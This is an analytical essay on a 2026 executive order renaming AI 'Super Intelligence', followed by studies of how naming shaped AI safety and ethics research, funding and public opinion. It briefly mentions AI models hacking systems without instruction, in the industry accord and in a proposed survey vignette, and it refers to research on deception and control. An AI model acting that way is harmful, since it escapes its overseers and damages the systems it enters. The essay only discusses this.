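Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text of Trump's order. Executive agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. They don't have to change existing regulations, contracts, grants or presidential orders. Trump added that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order contains no penalty, puts no duty on private companies and changes no statute.

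For now, "Super Intelligence" has the same legal meaning as "AI". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026) gives the statutory definition, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The biased hiring program and a bank's credit-scoring program both meet this definition. The definition also specifies objectives set by people, whereas researchers worry that superintelligence might pursue objectives nobody intended.

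Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new legal definition that reflects the capabilities he praises in the order's opening section. There he describes systems that amplify human ingenuity and let Americans do what was previously impossible in science and medicine. It is hard to write a definition that reflects those capabilities and also works in existing laws. If Kratsios includes only systems that fit Trump's description, laws that adopt the new definition may no longer cover the hiring program, because filtering résumés doesn't amplify human ingenuity. If he includes everything the old definition did, the government will still call that program Super Intelligence. Mondaq expects the proposal to affect the laws that authorise federal AI research and standards, including the CHIPS and Science Act.

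The deadline fell on Saturday, 28 November. The order does not require anyone to publish the proposal, and it apparently had not become public by early December. Only Congress can change the statute. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Democrats won both houses in the November elections, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Kratsios would therefore need votes from Democrats, who have little reason to adopt the president's word.

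### The case for the name and against it

Trump justified the change by telling the United Nations that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". He also argued in the order that today's systems far exceed what scientists had in mind when they named the field 70 years ago. A White House fact sheet, quoted by MeriTalk, added that "artificial intelligence" implies a machine that only imitates or automates human thought.

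The first reason depends on which sense of "artificial" people hear. The word can mean fake, as in artificial flowers, or made by people, as in artificial light, and the scientists who named the field presumably meant the latter. The second reason is stronger, because the best systems have changed enormously since the 1950s. But it only supports renaming those systems, and the order gives the same grand name to all AI. Someone who wanted a name for recent advances could have used "frontier AI", which at least excludes credit-scoring programs.

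Critics see the new name as marketing. Hindustan Times describes it as an attempt to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI, which people blame for higher electricity bills and lost jobs. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71 percent wanted stricter guardrails on AI, and 73 percent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Five weeks after the order, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It was too early to judge the new name's effect, but the early signs were poor.

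Trump's insistence on the term also drew complaints. Billy Binion, a reporter for *Reason* magazine, said that conservatives had long accused progressives of policing language and that the president was now doing the same. Former Republican congressman Adam Kinzinger said he would disregard anything said by anyone who endorsed the term. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* collected these reactions from social media, so they don't show how many people agreed.

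### How the agencies complied

Most agencies seem to have obeyed quickly. A State Department official told American diplomats to replace every mention of artificial intelligence in their documents and positions. NIST posted a notice that it was updating its communications. The departments of Energy, Labor and Homeland Security changed their websites, and the Justice Department had a Super Intelligence Task Force.

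On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President Vance and the Treasury secretary among its members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Because "intelligence" in Clayton's title refers to information collected by spies, someone new to the subject could easily mistake the force for an espionage unit.

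Officials also began to correct themselves and other people. On 13 November a telecommunications failure grounded every flight in the United States, and a reporter asked the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI might be responsible. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," he replied, then said he couldn't rule anything out. Hendrix thought Mullin might have been joking. Steven Levine, a nominee to the Securities and Exchange Commission, said "AI" at his Senate hearing and immediately told the senators he should have said "SI agent".

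Lawyers writing for Mondaq (2026) point out that a company that searches new federal documents for "artificial intelligence" may now find nothing and wrongly conclude that they contain no rules on AI. The statutes, older contracts and state laws still use the old term, so the company has to keep track of both terms.

The Census Bureau may have run into a similar difficulty. It now asks businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence", noting that this was formerly called artificial intelligence. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports the answers from the survey that ended on 1 November and the previous one.

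| Does the business use it? | Previous survey | 19 October to 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 24.6% | 24.2% |
| No | 65.8% | 61.9% |
| Do not know | 9.6% | 13.9% |

Nearly all of the rise in "do not know" answers matches a fall in "no" answers, as one would expect if some owners knew they had no AI but weren't sure about Super Intelligence. However, the AI Observatory found that the bureau's files don't show when the new wording began, so nobody outside the bureau can tell whether the wording caused the change.

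### Uptake outside the government

Several technology executives adopted the term within weeks. Elon Musk said he would rename his AI company from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, and he corrected himself after saying "AI" at a White House event. Mark Zuckerberg used "Super Intelligence" when he presented Meta's quarterly results. Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia defended the term in an interview with Bloomberg, and Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, also supported it.

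Their support is weak evidence that they find the word more accurate. On 8 October Trump wrote that the White House considered anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". *SIgh* (Siegler, 2026) calls the term a "litmus test of fealty" and argues that the heads of large companies have little choice but to use it, because the president's displeasure could hurt them and their shareholders. The word is also good advertising for anyone selling AI. Some companies had used it before, but not always favourably, as when OpenAI used it in its 2023 warning about human extinction.

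People with less to lose mostly kept saying "AI". Only about one in 12 posts about AI by Republican politicians used the new term, according to a Washington Post count cited in EconoTimes' *Republican Politicians Mostly Keep Using “AI” Despite Trump’s Push* (2026). Over several hours of panel discussions at the Federal Reserve, speakers said "AI" 141 times and "SI" or "super intelligence" 25 times. Even the conservative press resisted, and Yeni Şafak's *Trump says US market regulator to require 'super intelligence' term* reported Trump's complaint that Fox News and The Wall Street Journal "go out of their way" to say artificial intelligence.

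On 28 November, the day Kratsios's proposal was due, Trump criticised the Fox News presenter Shannon Bream for repeatedly saying "artificial". He wrote that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, would soon make "Super Intelligence" mandatory, but did not explain for whom. According to the Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), the SEC could issue guidance and have its staff ask companies why their filings use another term, or it could define the term and treat similar ones as misleading to investors. A binding rule would probably require the SEC to weigh the costs and benefits of making companies change the word, and a company could sue, arguing that the government was compelling its speech.

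William Birdthistle, a former director of one of the SEC's divisions, told The Atlantic that he saw no legally credible way to make the term compulsory. Key4biz adds that in 2015 an appeals court limited the SEC's power to prescribe companies' wording. The SEC has changed its own wording. On 3 December it published a statement by its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, called "Responsible Use of Super Intelligence in Financial Reporting: The Guiding Principles Still Hold", according to Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). An accountant will probably take the term to mean software that helps to prepare a company's accounts, while a reader of Bostrom might take it to mean a machine far more intelligent than humans.

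### Two meanings of one word

Reporters compared the order with Trump's earlier renamings. The web page for *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) is titled "First a gulf, then a lake, now a technology". Trump had renamed the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America, and Lake Ontario Lake America. Those changes annoyed Mexico and Canada, but everyone still knew which body of water he meant. "Super Intelligence", however, was already "an existing term of art", as *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) put it, so people could confuse AI in general with what the term already meant.

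Suppose an official writes that "agencies shall expand the use of superintelligence". Under the order's definition, the passport office could comply by adding a chatbot to its website. The White House launched something similar on the day of the order, a portal called America.gov that uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to answer questions about government services. A researcher who uses the word as Bostrom did would read the same sentence as an instruction to hand government work to a still hypothetical machine, one far more capable than the people overseeing it, who might be unable to correct it or switch it off.

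Spelling partly distinguishes the two meanings, since researchers write "superintelligence" as one lower-case word and the order uses "Super Intelligence", two capitalized words. But the terms sound the same in speech, and journalists have already printed Trump's slogan both ways. In one report, whoever wins "superintelligence" wins, and in another, whoever wins "Super Intelligence" does. The first version sounds like a race to build a superhuman machine, though Bostrom would doubt that the builder wins anything, while the second sounds like competition for a market.

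The government's usage also makes a proposed ban on superintelligence confusing. On 23 September, the day after Trump's speech at the United Nations, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence, which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes as "one type of AI". They don't want to ban other AI, and they also envision a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. Sanders wanted the subject to be an election issue and told Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, that candidates had to start talking about it now. Within a week, the government was using almost the same word for all AI, and under that meaning a ban would shut down America.gov and outlaw the hiring program.

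A court probably wouldn't read a bill that way if the bill defined its own terms, but an opponent in a television debate might. This could happen soon, because Crowell & Moring lists bans on superintelligence among the ideas with some support from both parties in the new Congress. Congress would also have to vote on any official definition of Super Intelligence. If it created a Department of Artificial Intelligence, the law would require the executive branch to use a name that Trump has said it will not acknowledge.

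The order also turns a term used in warnings into a term of praise. A scientist who told a committee in 2025 that superintelligence might kill everyone was using a word with an alarming history. If she says the same thing now, an official may think she means the passport chatbot, and she first has to explain that she doesn't. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*, Trump first floated the term to allay industry leaders' concerns about the risks of AI. That doesn't prove he meant to take the word away from them, since he complained consistently about "artificial" and seems to have reached "super" by trying one superlative after another.

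### Names in an agreement

On the day he signed the order, Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI) also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's new word in its title. Its subtitle, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", includes "frontier", the word the companies had chosen for themselves in 2023.

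The subtitle describes the contents better than the title does. The signatories wrote that "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" should adopt four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent outside auditor, and set up a board committee to oversee all this. The order defines Super Intelligence broadly enough to include a bank's credit-scoring program, so the bank would also need a board committee if these duties applied to everything under that definition.

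One purpose of the controls is to keep models from hacking into computer systems in ways nobody intended. The document with the most flattering title therefore deals partly with the danger that "superintelligence" used to suggest, but it has no legal force. Trump called the Accord morally binding, while the Republican speaker of the House described it as a set of voluntary commitments. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

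Arnold & Porter nevertheless warn that a company could face legal action if it misleads investors or customers about whether it is keeping its promises. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the White House said in December that the companies would set up their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and wanted the oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027.

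## Effects on alliances, funding and research

Trump could change the word on a government website within days without changing the software behind it. People who argue about names usually expect the right word to have larger effects, such as winning allies, attracting money or turning researchers towards a neglected problem. The table compares what happened to each name or group of closely related names.

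| Name | Proposer | Audience | Includes | Leaves out | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI | Yudkowsky, 2001 | Programmers and supporters of his institute | Machines that benefit people and don't harm them | Misuse by people, present social harms | MIRI replaced it in late 2014 |
| Control problem | Bostrom, 2014 | Philosophers and general readers | Restraining a superintelligence or shaping its motives | Whether its makers' own aims are good | "AI control" now mostly means restraint; officials discuss "loss of control" |
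| Value alignment, then AI alignment | Russell and MIRI, 2014 | AI researchers | Giving machines good or intended goals | In many versions, whose goals count | Widely used by 2018, with several definitions |
| Alignment of language models | OpenAI, 2022 | Customers and machine-learning researchers | Training a model to do what its user intends | Problems specific to superhuman systems | A stage in making a product |
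| AI safety | Muehlhauser, 2014; Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Researchers, later governments | Accidents of any size, later almost any harm | Very little | Still common, but two governments dropped it from their institutes' names |
| Trustworthy and responsible AI | The European Commission's expert group; Microsoft | Companies, consumers and regulators | Fairness, privacy, robustness and oversight | Machines that resist their makers | Partly EU law, partly company procedure |
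| Frontier AI | Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Legislators and AI companies | The most capable general-purpose models | Most narrow systems, such as hiring programs | Three American states use it in their laws |
| AI security | The British government, 2025 | Defence and police officials, allies | Cyberattacks, weapons and crime | Bias | The British institute still studies misaligned behaviour too |
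| Super Intelligence | Trump, 2026 | Federal agencies | All AI | Any particular danger | Required in federal documents, less common elsewhere |

The names that had the most success in law came with a list of requirements or a training threshold, which may have helped them more than the wording did.

### Who writes papers with whom

If "safety" and "ethics" divide researchers into two camps, people in one should seldom work with people in the other. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) tested this on 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted the papers in three steps.

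1. They drew up 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias", and kept the 11,831 papers that used at least one of them.
2. A language model read the titles and abstracts and removed papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442.
3. They divided the number of safety terms in each paper by the total number of safety and ethics terms. A score of 1 meant pure safety and 0 meant pure ethics. A paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scored 0.75 and counted as mixed.

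This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. Roytburg and Miller then scored the authors in the same way, excluded those with only one paper, and linked any two who had written a paper together. They found that 83.1 percent of the links joined authors from the same camp.

The figures for each camp are lower, at 73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics, because a link between the camps counts as an outside link for both. Out of every 100 links, about 47 joined two safety authors, 36 joined two ethics authors and 17 crossed between the camps. If authors had chosen partners without regard to camp, about half the links would have crossed.

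The gap is wide, but these percentages are consistent only if the calculation has just two groups. Roytburg and Miller scored 51 percent of the 4,564 authors as mixed, so they seem to have either left these people out or assigned them to a camp. A field where half the regular authors have used both vocabularies is less divided than the headline figure makes it look. But an author with ten papers on reward hacking counts as mixed after mentioning disinformation once.

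Their other measures show a weaker division. They traced chains of co-authors, counting two people who have both written with a third as two steps apart. Within five steps, 16.9 percent of the pairs with one person from each camp were connected, compared with 21.5 percent when the camp labels were shuffled at random. But only 15.0 percent of pairs within ethics were connected, so ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another. Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the camps depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest chains between the camps. With shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9 percent, so most of this concentration comes from a few researchers writing with a great many others, whichever camp they belong to.

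### Whether the names divided them

Roytburg and Miller can't show that the names caused the separation, because they used the names to identify the camps. Their safety list includes "AI safety", and their ethics list includes "AI ethics", "responsible AI" and "trustworthy AI". If two teams ran the same test on a hiring program, and one called it a safety test while the other called it an assessment of trustworthy AI, the study might put them in different camps.

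Differences in training explain some of the distance. Bo and colleagues interviewed 17 researchers after their survey and concluded that disagreements over what counts as valid evidence came largely from incompatible ideas about knowledge and unfamiliarity with studies of people. Some researchers also felt pressure from their mentors and institutions, and many lacked time, money or access to participants. One interviewee complained about people's "obsession with a single metric".

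The same difference appears in published work. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) examined 69,290 conference papers and found that 94 percent of safety papers relied on automated measurements, compared with 69 percent of ethics papers. Only about 1 percent of safety papers included a study of people, compared with 10 percent of ethics papers. A researcher who has spent years learning to analyse a model's internal workings can't easily join a study of welfare claimants, even if both fields use the same name.

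Roytburg and Miller blame the separation between safety and ethics research mainly on institutions, including separate conferences, departments and sources of funding. Separate conferences can explain only part of it, since Silva and Oduro found about two-thirds of ethics papers at the same general conferences where safety researchers publish. But names can keep people apart within a conference. Even the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI has tended to ask for safety and ethics papers in separate tracks. Authors then have to choose a track, which may determine who reviews the paper and who hears the talk. This suggests that the names helped maintain a separation that began with differences in training and interests.

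Silva and Oduro think the word "safety" does more damage than that. Drawing on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, they argue that the field's definition of safety determines whose injuries count as a catastrophe and whose as mere bias. Of the 254 papers they found that focused on race, only three described the racial harm in the language of safety. Several of the others showed that filters for toxic language, or the training that makes chatbots polite, harmed speakers of African American English. Although the filters and training are safety measures, the researchers described the harm as a problem of ethics.

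Silva and Oduro's definitions place most work on social bias under ethics, so they coded each paper's vocabulary separately to avoid circular reasoning. The result is good evidence that the names affect where people discuss a problem, but weaker evidence that a different name would have led safety researchers to study race. Companies' published frameworks for their frontier models suggest that a name doesn't determine what people leave out. Most cover only weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but Nvidia's includes "unlawful discrimination at scale", and the AI company Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes.

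### Three ways to count safety papers

*AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), which predates the two studies of the camps, counted publications up to 2019. It treated ethics, policy, fairness and privacy as branches of AI safety, so it did not measure a gap between safety and ethics. It found rapid growth from 2015, most of it in research on explaining how AI systems reach their answers.

The three studies would probably classify some imaginary papers as follows.

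| Paper | Juric and colleagues | Roytburg and Miller | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests a hiring program for gender bias | Safety | Ethics | Ethics |
| Helps a car's camera recognise damaged road signs | Safety | Safety | Neither |
| Works out what the internal parts of a language model do | Safety | Safety | Safety |

Silva and Oduro reserve "safety" for work on highly capable systems and put the road signs under reliability. They compared their classifications with Roytburg and Miller's for 4,317 papers in both studies. They agreed on 81 percent of the ethics papers but counted only 27 percent of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers as safety. A claim that AI safety research has doubled may therefore hold under only one of the two definitions.

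### What safety researchers study

Silva and Oduro collected papers from the main programmes of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used one language model to sort the papers into safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning. They used a second to examine the likely safety and ethics papers more closely, remove those that mentioned the subject only in passing, and record the topics and methods of the rest. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

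When another company's model repeated the work, its decisions matched 98 percent of the originals at the first stage, but only 85 percent at the second, which determined which papers to keep. One of the researchers checked 131 disagreements by hand and preferred the original label in 96. The totals are therefore approximate, but errors of this size could hardly account for the growth that Silva and Oduro found. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 percent of all papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent), when they slightly outnumbered ethics papers.

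The subjects changed as well. The numbers of papers below are estimates from the published percentages.

| Subject | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 17.6% (about 6 papers) | 0.6% (about 8) |
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% (about 19) | 32.5% (about 420) |
| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling | 18% (about 6) | 60% (about 770) |

Agent foundations, the main subject of MIRI's early agenda, is the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions. Researchers published about as many papers on it as before, but its share of the field fell because the rest of the field grew enormously. Silva and Oduro warn that the shares for 2020 are unstable because there were so few papers. Conference papers are also a poor guide to interest in this subject. Juric and colleagues noted that MIRI had decided not to publish most of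 its work, and that many ideas about AI safety appear only on blogs.

In Silva and Oduro's scheme, all 398 papers in the growing group on capability control and unlearning are about alignment training, which shapes how a model behaves. Bostrom used "capability control" to mean boxes and tripwires, so his readers could mistake the group's growth for a shift from shaping a machine's motives to confining it.

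Silva and Oduro say language models caused the change in research topics, which is more convincing than an explanation based on names. Red-teaming, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave, is much easier when there are chatbots to attack. Researchers called their work "AI safety" in both 2020 and 2025, so the name alone can't explain why their topics changed.

However, the name may have helped the field grow. Safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024. By then Britain and the United States had their AI Safety Institutes, and this official approval may have persuaded some professors that safety was a respectable subject. But millions of people had also just started using chatbots, which gave professors a new technology to study, and the yearly totals can't separate the two influences.

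Ethics researchers had access to the same chatbots, yet fairness stayed at about 40 percent of ethics papers throughout and privacy at about 22 percent. They did study the new models. About 37 of the papers on race in 2025 dealt with language models or other generative AI, up from one in 2020. But they mostly asked their old questions about the new systems, whereas many safety researchers took up questions that only made sense once those systems existed.

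People who fear extinction gained less from the growth than the totals suggest. Over the six years, only 28 of the safety papers at these conferences, or 1.3 percent, dealt mainly with controlling hostile models, detecting deception, testing for dangerous capabilities or preventing biological attacks, even though such dangers feature heavily in the public case for the field. Companies and independent researchers also publish such work elsewhere, so the total is larger.

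### The words on the grants

Russell's early funding shows how hard it is to attribute funding to a project's name. The Future of Life Institute recommended $342,727 for his project "Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning", according to *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (Kumar, 2016). (Metareasoning means deciding how long to think before acting.) Russell proposed to develop a mathematical framework for value alignment, and the money supported work on the game in which a robot has to learn what a human wants. In the summer of 2016 Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, granted over $5.5 million, about 16 times as much, for Russell's new centre at Berkeley.

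The smaller grant had "value alignment" in its title but came from a programme for "AI safety research". The centre that received the larger one calls its subject "human-compatible" AI, and Russell said its aims included "provably beneficial" AI. These are four names for closely related work, and there is no way to tell whether any of them influenced the funders. Russell had also co-written the field's standard textbook, so he might have raised the money under another name.

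Titles are also an uncertain guide to what the money funded. The publications Kumar lists under the value alignment grant include the game, but also a paper on Monte Carlo tree search, a general planning technique. The same safety programme recommended $76,318 for a doctoral student's project, "Optimal Transition to the AI Economy". That project would count as AI safety if grants were added up by programme, but probably as economics if they were sorted by title.

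The names were no better a guide to where resources later went. OpenAI's superalignment team reportedly never got the computing power it was promised, and the British institute funded outside research on alignment after it had put "security" in its name.

A name might still change who applies for funding. Renaming a programme with a fixed budget of $10 million can't increase the total, but it may attract cryptographers instead of philosophers. Lists of successful grants would show only part of this effect, because they leave out unsuccessful applicants and people who read the title and didn't apply.

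### What surveys can tell

Researchers have run many experiments on how people respond to messages about AI, but most vary the danger or the policy along with the words. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, came fairly close to testing names when it measured responses to different ways of presenting effective altruism and related causes. In one study, as a team member summarised it, "AI safety" and "pandemic preparedness" did about as well as "global catastrophic risk reduction". Rethink Priorities reported that all three were more popular than climate change and effective altruism, and that longtermism came last. But these are names for different causes, so someone who prefers AI safety to longtermism may simply care more about computers than about people in the distant future. The study also doesn't show whether "AI security" would do better.

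GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* describes an experiment on what Americans consider to be AI, automation, machine learning and robotics. The experiment did not measure how much those words worry people. The same survey asked about 15 global risks. On average, people gave cyberattacks a 68 percent chance and harmful consequences of AI a 45 percent chance, and they expected cyberattacks to do more damage. These results don't show whether the name "AI security" would win more support by reminding people of hackers, though that is plausible, because the survey compared two different dangers rather than two names for the same one.

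The content of a message clearly matters. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that threats to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found in an experiment with 2,142 Americans that good news about AI's effects on the environment reduced support for regulation. These results suggest that the word "existential" may be a poor way to mobilise the public, but messages about children's safety and extinction describe different threats, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the word.

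*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge invented proposals that differ in several features at once. Respondents in seven countries considered rules for AI in workplaces, policing and war. Each proposal prioritized either innovation or safety, relied on either public oversight or self-regulation, and applied either nationally or internationally. People generally preferred proposals that prioritized safety. But "safety" here was a policy aim that competed with innovation, so the experiment shows what people want a law to do, not what they want it to be called.

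In Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. The survey had separate questions about "Expert-level" and "Superhuman" AI, but those terms describe machines with different abilities, so any difference in the answers could come from the abilities or the wording. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86 percent of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and few of them would have needed to know the term "control problem" to support one.

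Experiments on names are difficult whether or not they define AI for participants. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) explains that the organisation surveyed 250 people about what AI is before testing its messages, because its earlier research had found that the public understood AI poorly and it wanted a consistent definition for the later experiments. That makes sense for most purposes, but in a test of names the definition may influence people more than the name does. Without a definition, one participant may be thinking of a chatbot and another of a robot soldier.

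Trump's poll on a new name for AI attracted almost 30,000 votes in about an hour, according to NDTV Profit's *'Very Ineloquent’: Trump Calls For Public Vote To Rename Artificial Intelligence*. The poll was far larger than the academic studies of messages but much less informative, because the voters were people who followed the president and chose to answer. He also asked which name they liked, not whether it made them more or less worried.

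Changing a name can also give opponents an argument. In the United Nations speech where he announced his own new term for AI, Trump called warnings about AI a hoax and compared them to warnings about global warming. Știrile ProTV's *Trump a anunțat că SUA va redenumi oficial inteligența artificială* reports his claim that people had changed "global warming" to "climate change" because the planet was cooling. The planet was not cooling, but researchers who move from "safety" to "security" can expect a similar accusation, that they changed the word because their first prediction failed.

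### How to isolate the effect of a name

A simple experiment could test the effect of the name directly. Researchers could show all participants the same news story about a model that broke into a company's computers without being told to, but call it an "AI safety" failure for a randomly chosen half and an "AI security" failure for the rest. They would then ask participants whether the government should require licences.

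The sample would have to be large, because changing one word probably has a small effect. Suppose 50 percent support licences under one name and 55 percent under the other. The researchers would need about 3,100 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. With 1,063 people in two equal groups, they could reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more.

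Such a test is harder to run on an organisation. The ideal case would be an institute that changed its name but kept the same staff, budget and instructions. The British institute doesn't qualify, because the government dropped bias from its focus when renaming it. MIRI's 2013 name change has the advantage that the sale of its conference determined the timing. But MIRI's work was also changing, so a change in its donors or recruits could have had several causes.

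Trump's order may provide a better opportunity to measure the effect of a name. Suppose a federal grant programme keeps its budget and rules, replaces "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its call for proposals, and sees applications rise from 200 to 260. Meanwhile, applications to a similar state programme that still says "AI" rise from 100 to 120. Federal applications grew by 30 percent and state applications by 20 percent, so the new name might explain the extra 10 percentage points if both would otherwise have grown at the same rate. However, Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) points out that the term already had another meaning, so some of the extra applicants might have misunderstood the call. Others might have responded to the president's enthusiasm and not to the word.

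A private funder could avoid the second problem by sending out the same call for proposals under two titles, "AI safety" and "AI security", and choosing at random which title each university receives. Everyone at a university would have to get the same title, because colleagues would compare their letters. The funder could compare the applicants' fields as soon as applications arrived, and a few years later it could compare what the winners had studied and whom they had written papers with.
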